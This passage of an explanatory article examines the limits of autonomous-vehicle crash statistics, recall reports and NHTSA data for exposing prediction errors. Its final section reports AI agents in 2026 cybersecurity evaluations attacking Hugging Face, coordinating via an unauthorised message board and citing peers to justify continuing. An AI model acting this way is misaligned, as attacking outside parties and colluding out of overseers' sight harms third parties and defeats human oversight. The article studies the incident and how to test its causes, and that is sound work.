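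The comparison has other limits. The human drivers include people who were drunk or distracted, so a car can beat the average and still drive worse than an attentive person. Waymo's injury rate is 81% below that of human drivers, partly because about half of its cars in these crashes had nobody inside. Waymo supplies the mileage figures. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so there is no equivalent rate for Zoox.

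Raw counts are even harder to interpret. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but it also put more cars on the road. Most of these crashes were minor. In 82 of the 186 it had reported by early October 2026, the Waymo car had stopped before the collision.

A system can have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault in prediction. The data in the study end in December 2024, before Waymo released the software that misread school buses. Newer crash data wouldn't reveal the fault either, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash. Regulators learned about the problem through videos and complaints from school districts, whose buses often carry cameras.

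### What incident reports leave out

Most prediction errors do no harm and leave no public record. Suppose the merging car's software estimates a 0.995 probability that the other driver will yield, when the true probability is 0.95, and the car merges 100 times. About 95 drivers yield, and nobody reports anything. Of the five who don't, perhaps four brake or swerve in time. The public record then contains one crash, although the car should have waited all 100 times.

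A crash doesn't prove that a prediction was wrong, since a driver who yields 99.5% of the time sometimes doesn't yield. To measure prediction errors, researchers need the forecasts that came true as well as those that didn't. The companies could measure these errors from their own logs by comparing what their software predicted with what other road users did, and could publish the forecast error for each kind of situation.

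Recall reports are more useful than crash statistics for explaining individual failures, but the companies write the explanations themselves. The federal form has a space for the cause of the defect. Cruise left it blank for the bus and Waymo left it blank for the towed pickup, although both described the wrong prediction elsewhere on the form. Zoox used the space to repeat its description of the defect. None of the three gave the probability that the software had assigned to its prediction, or said whether the fault lay in the training data, a missing category or something else. Waymo also didn't say which way its software had predicted the pickup would move.

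The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA contain less. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had passages blacked out, and some were blacked out completely. Counts from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold that month. Before then, companies had to report any physical contact.

Recalls are also a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is. A company files a recall when it or the regulator decides that a fault is a safety defect, and a fault with an odd pattern is easier to recognise than slight overconfidence in the predictions about every driver. The cases here show that wrong predictions can cause collisions, but not what share of collisions they cause.

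### Software agents that cite their peers

Public records of software agents are even sparser. In 2026, OpenAI agents in cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, describes reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it acts, in which agents gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. This is weak evidence about motive. Anderson points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have cited their peers to justify what they were doing anyway. The few published examples, which OpenAI presented in a conference talk, can't show how many agents reasoned this way. A written reason may also have little to do with what caused the action. To find out whether the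 peers made a difference, researchers would have to run the same evaluation with and without the message board and compare how many agents continued the attack.
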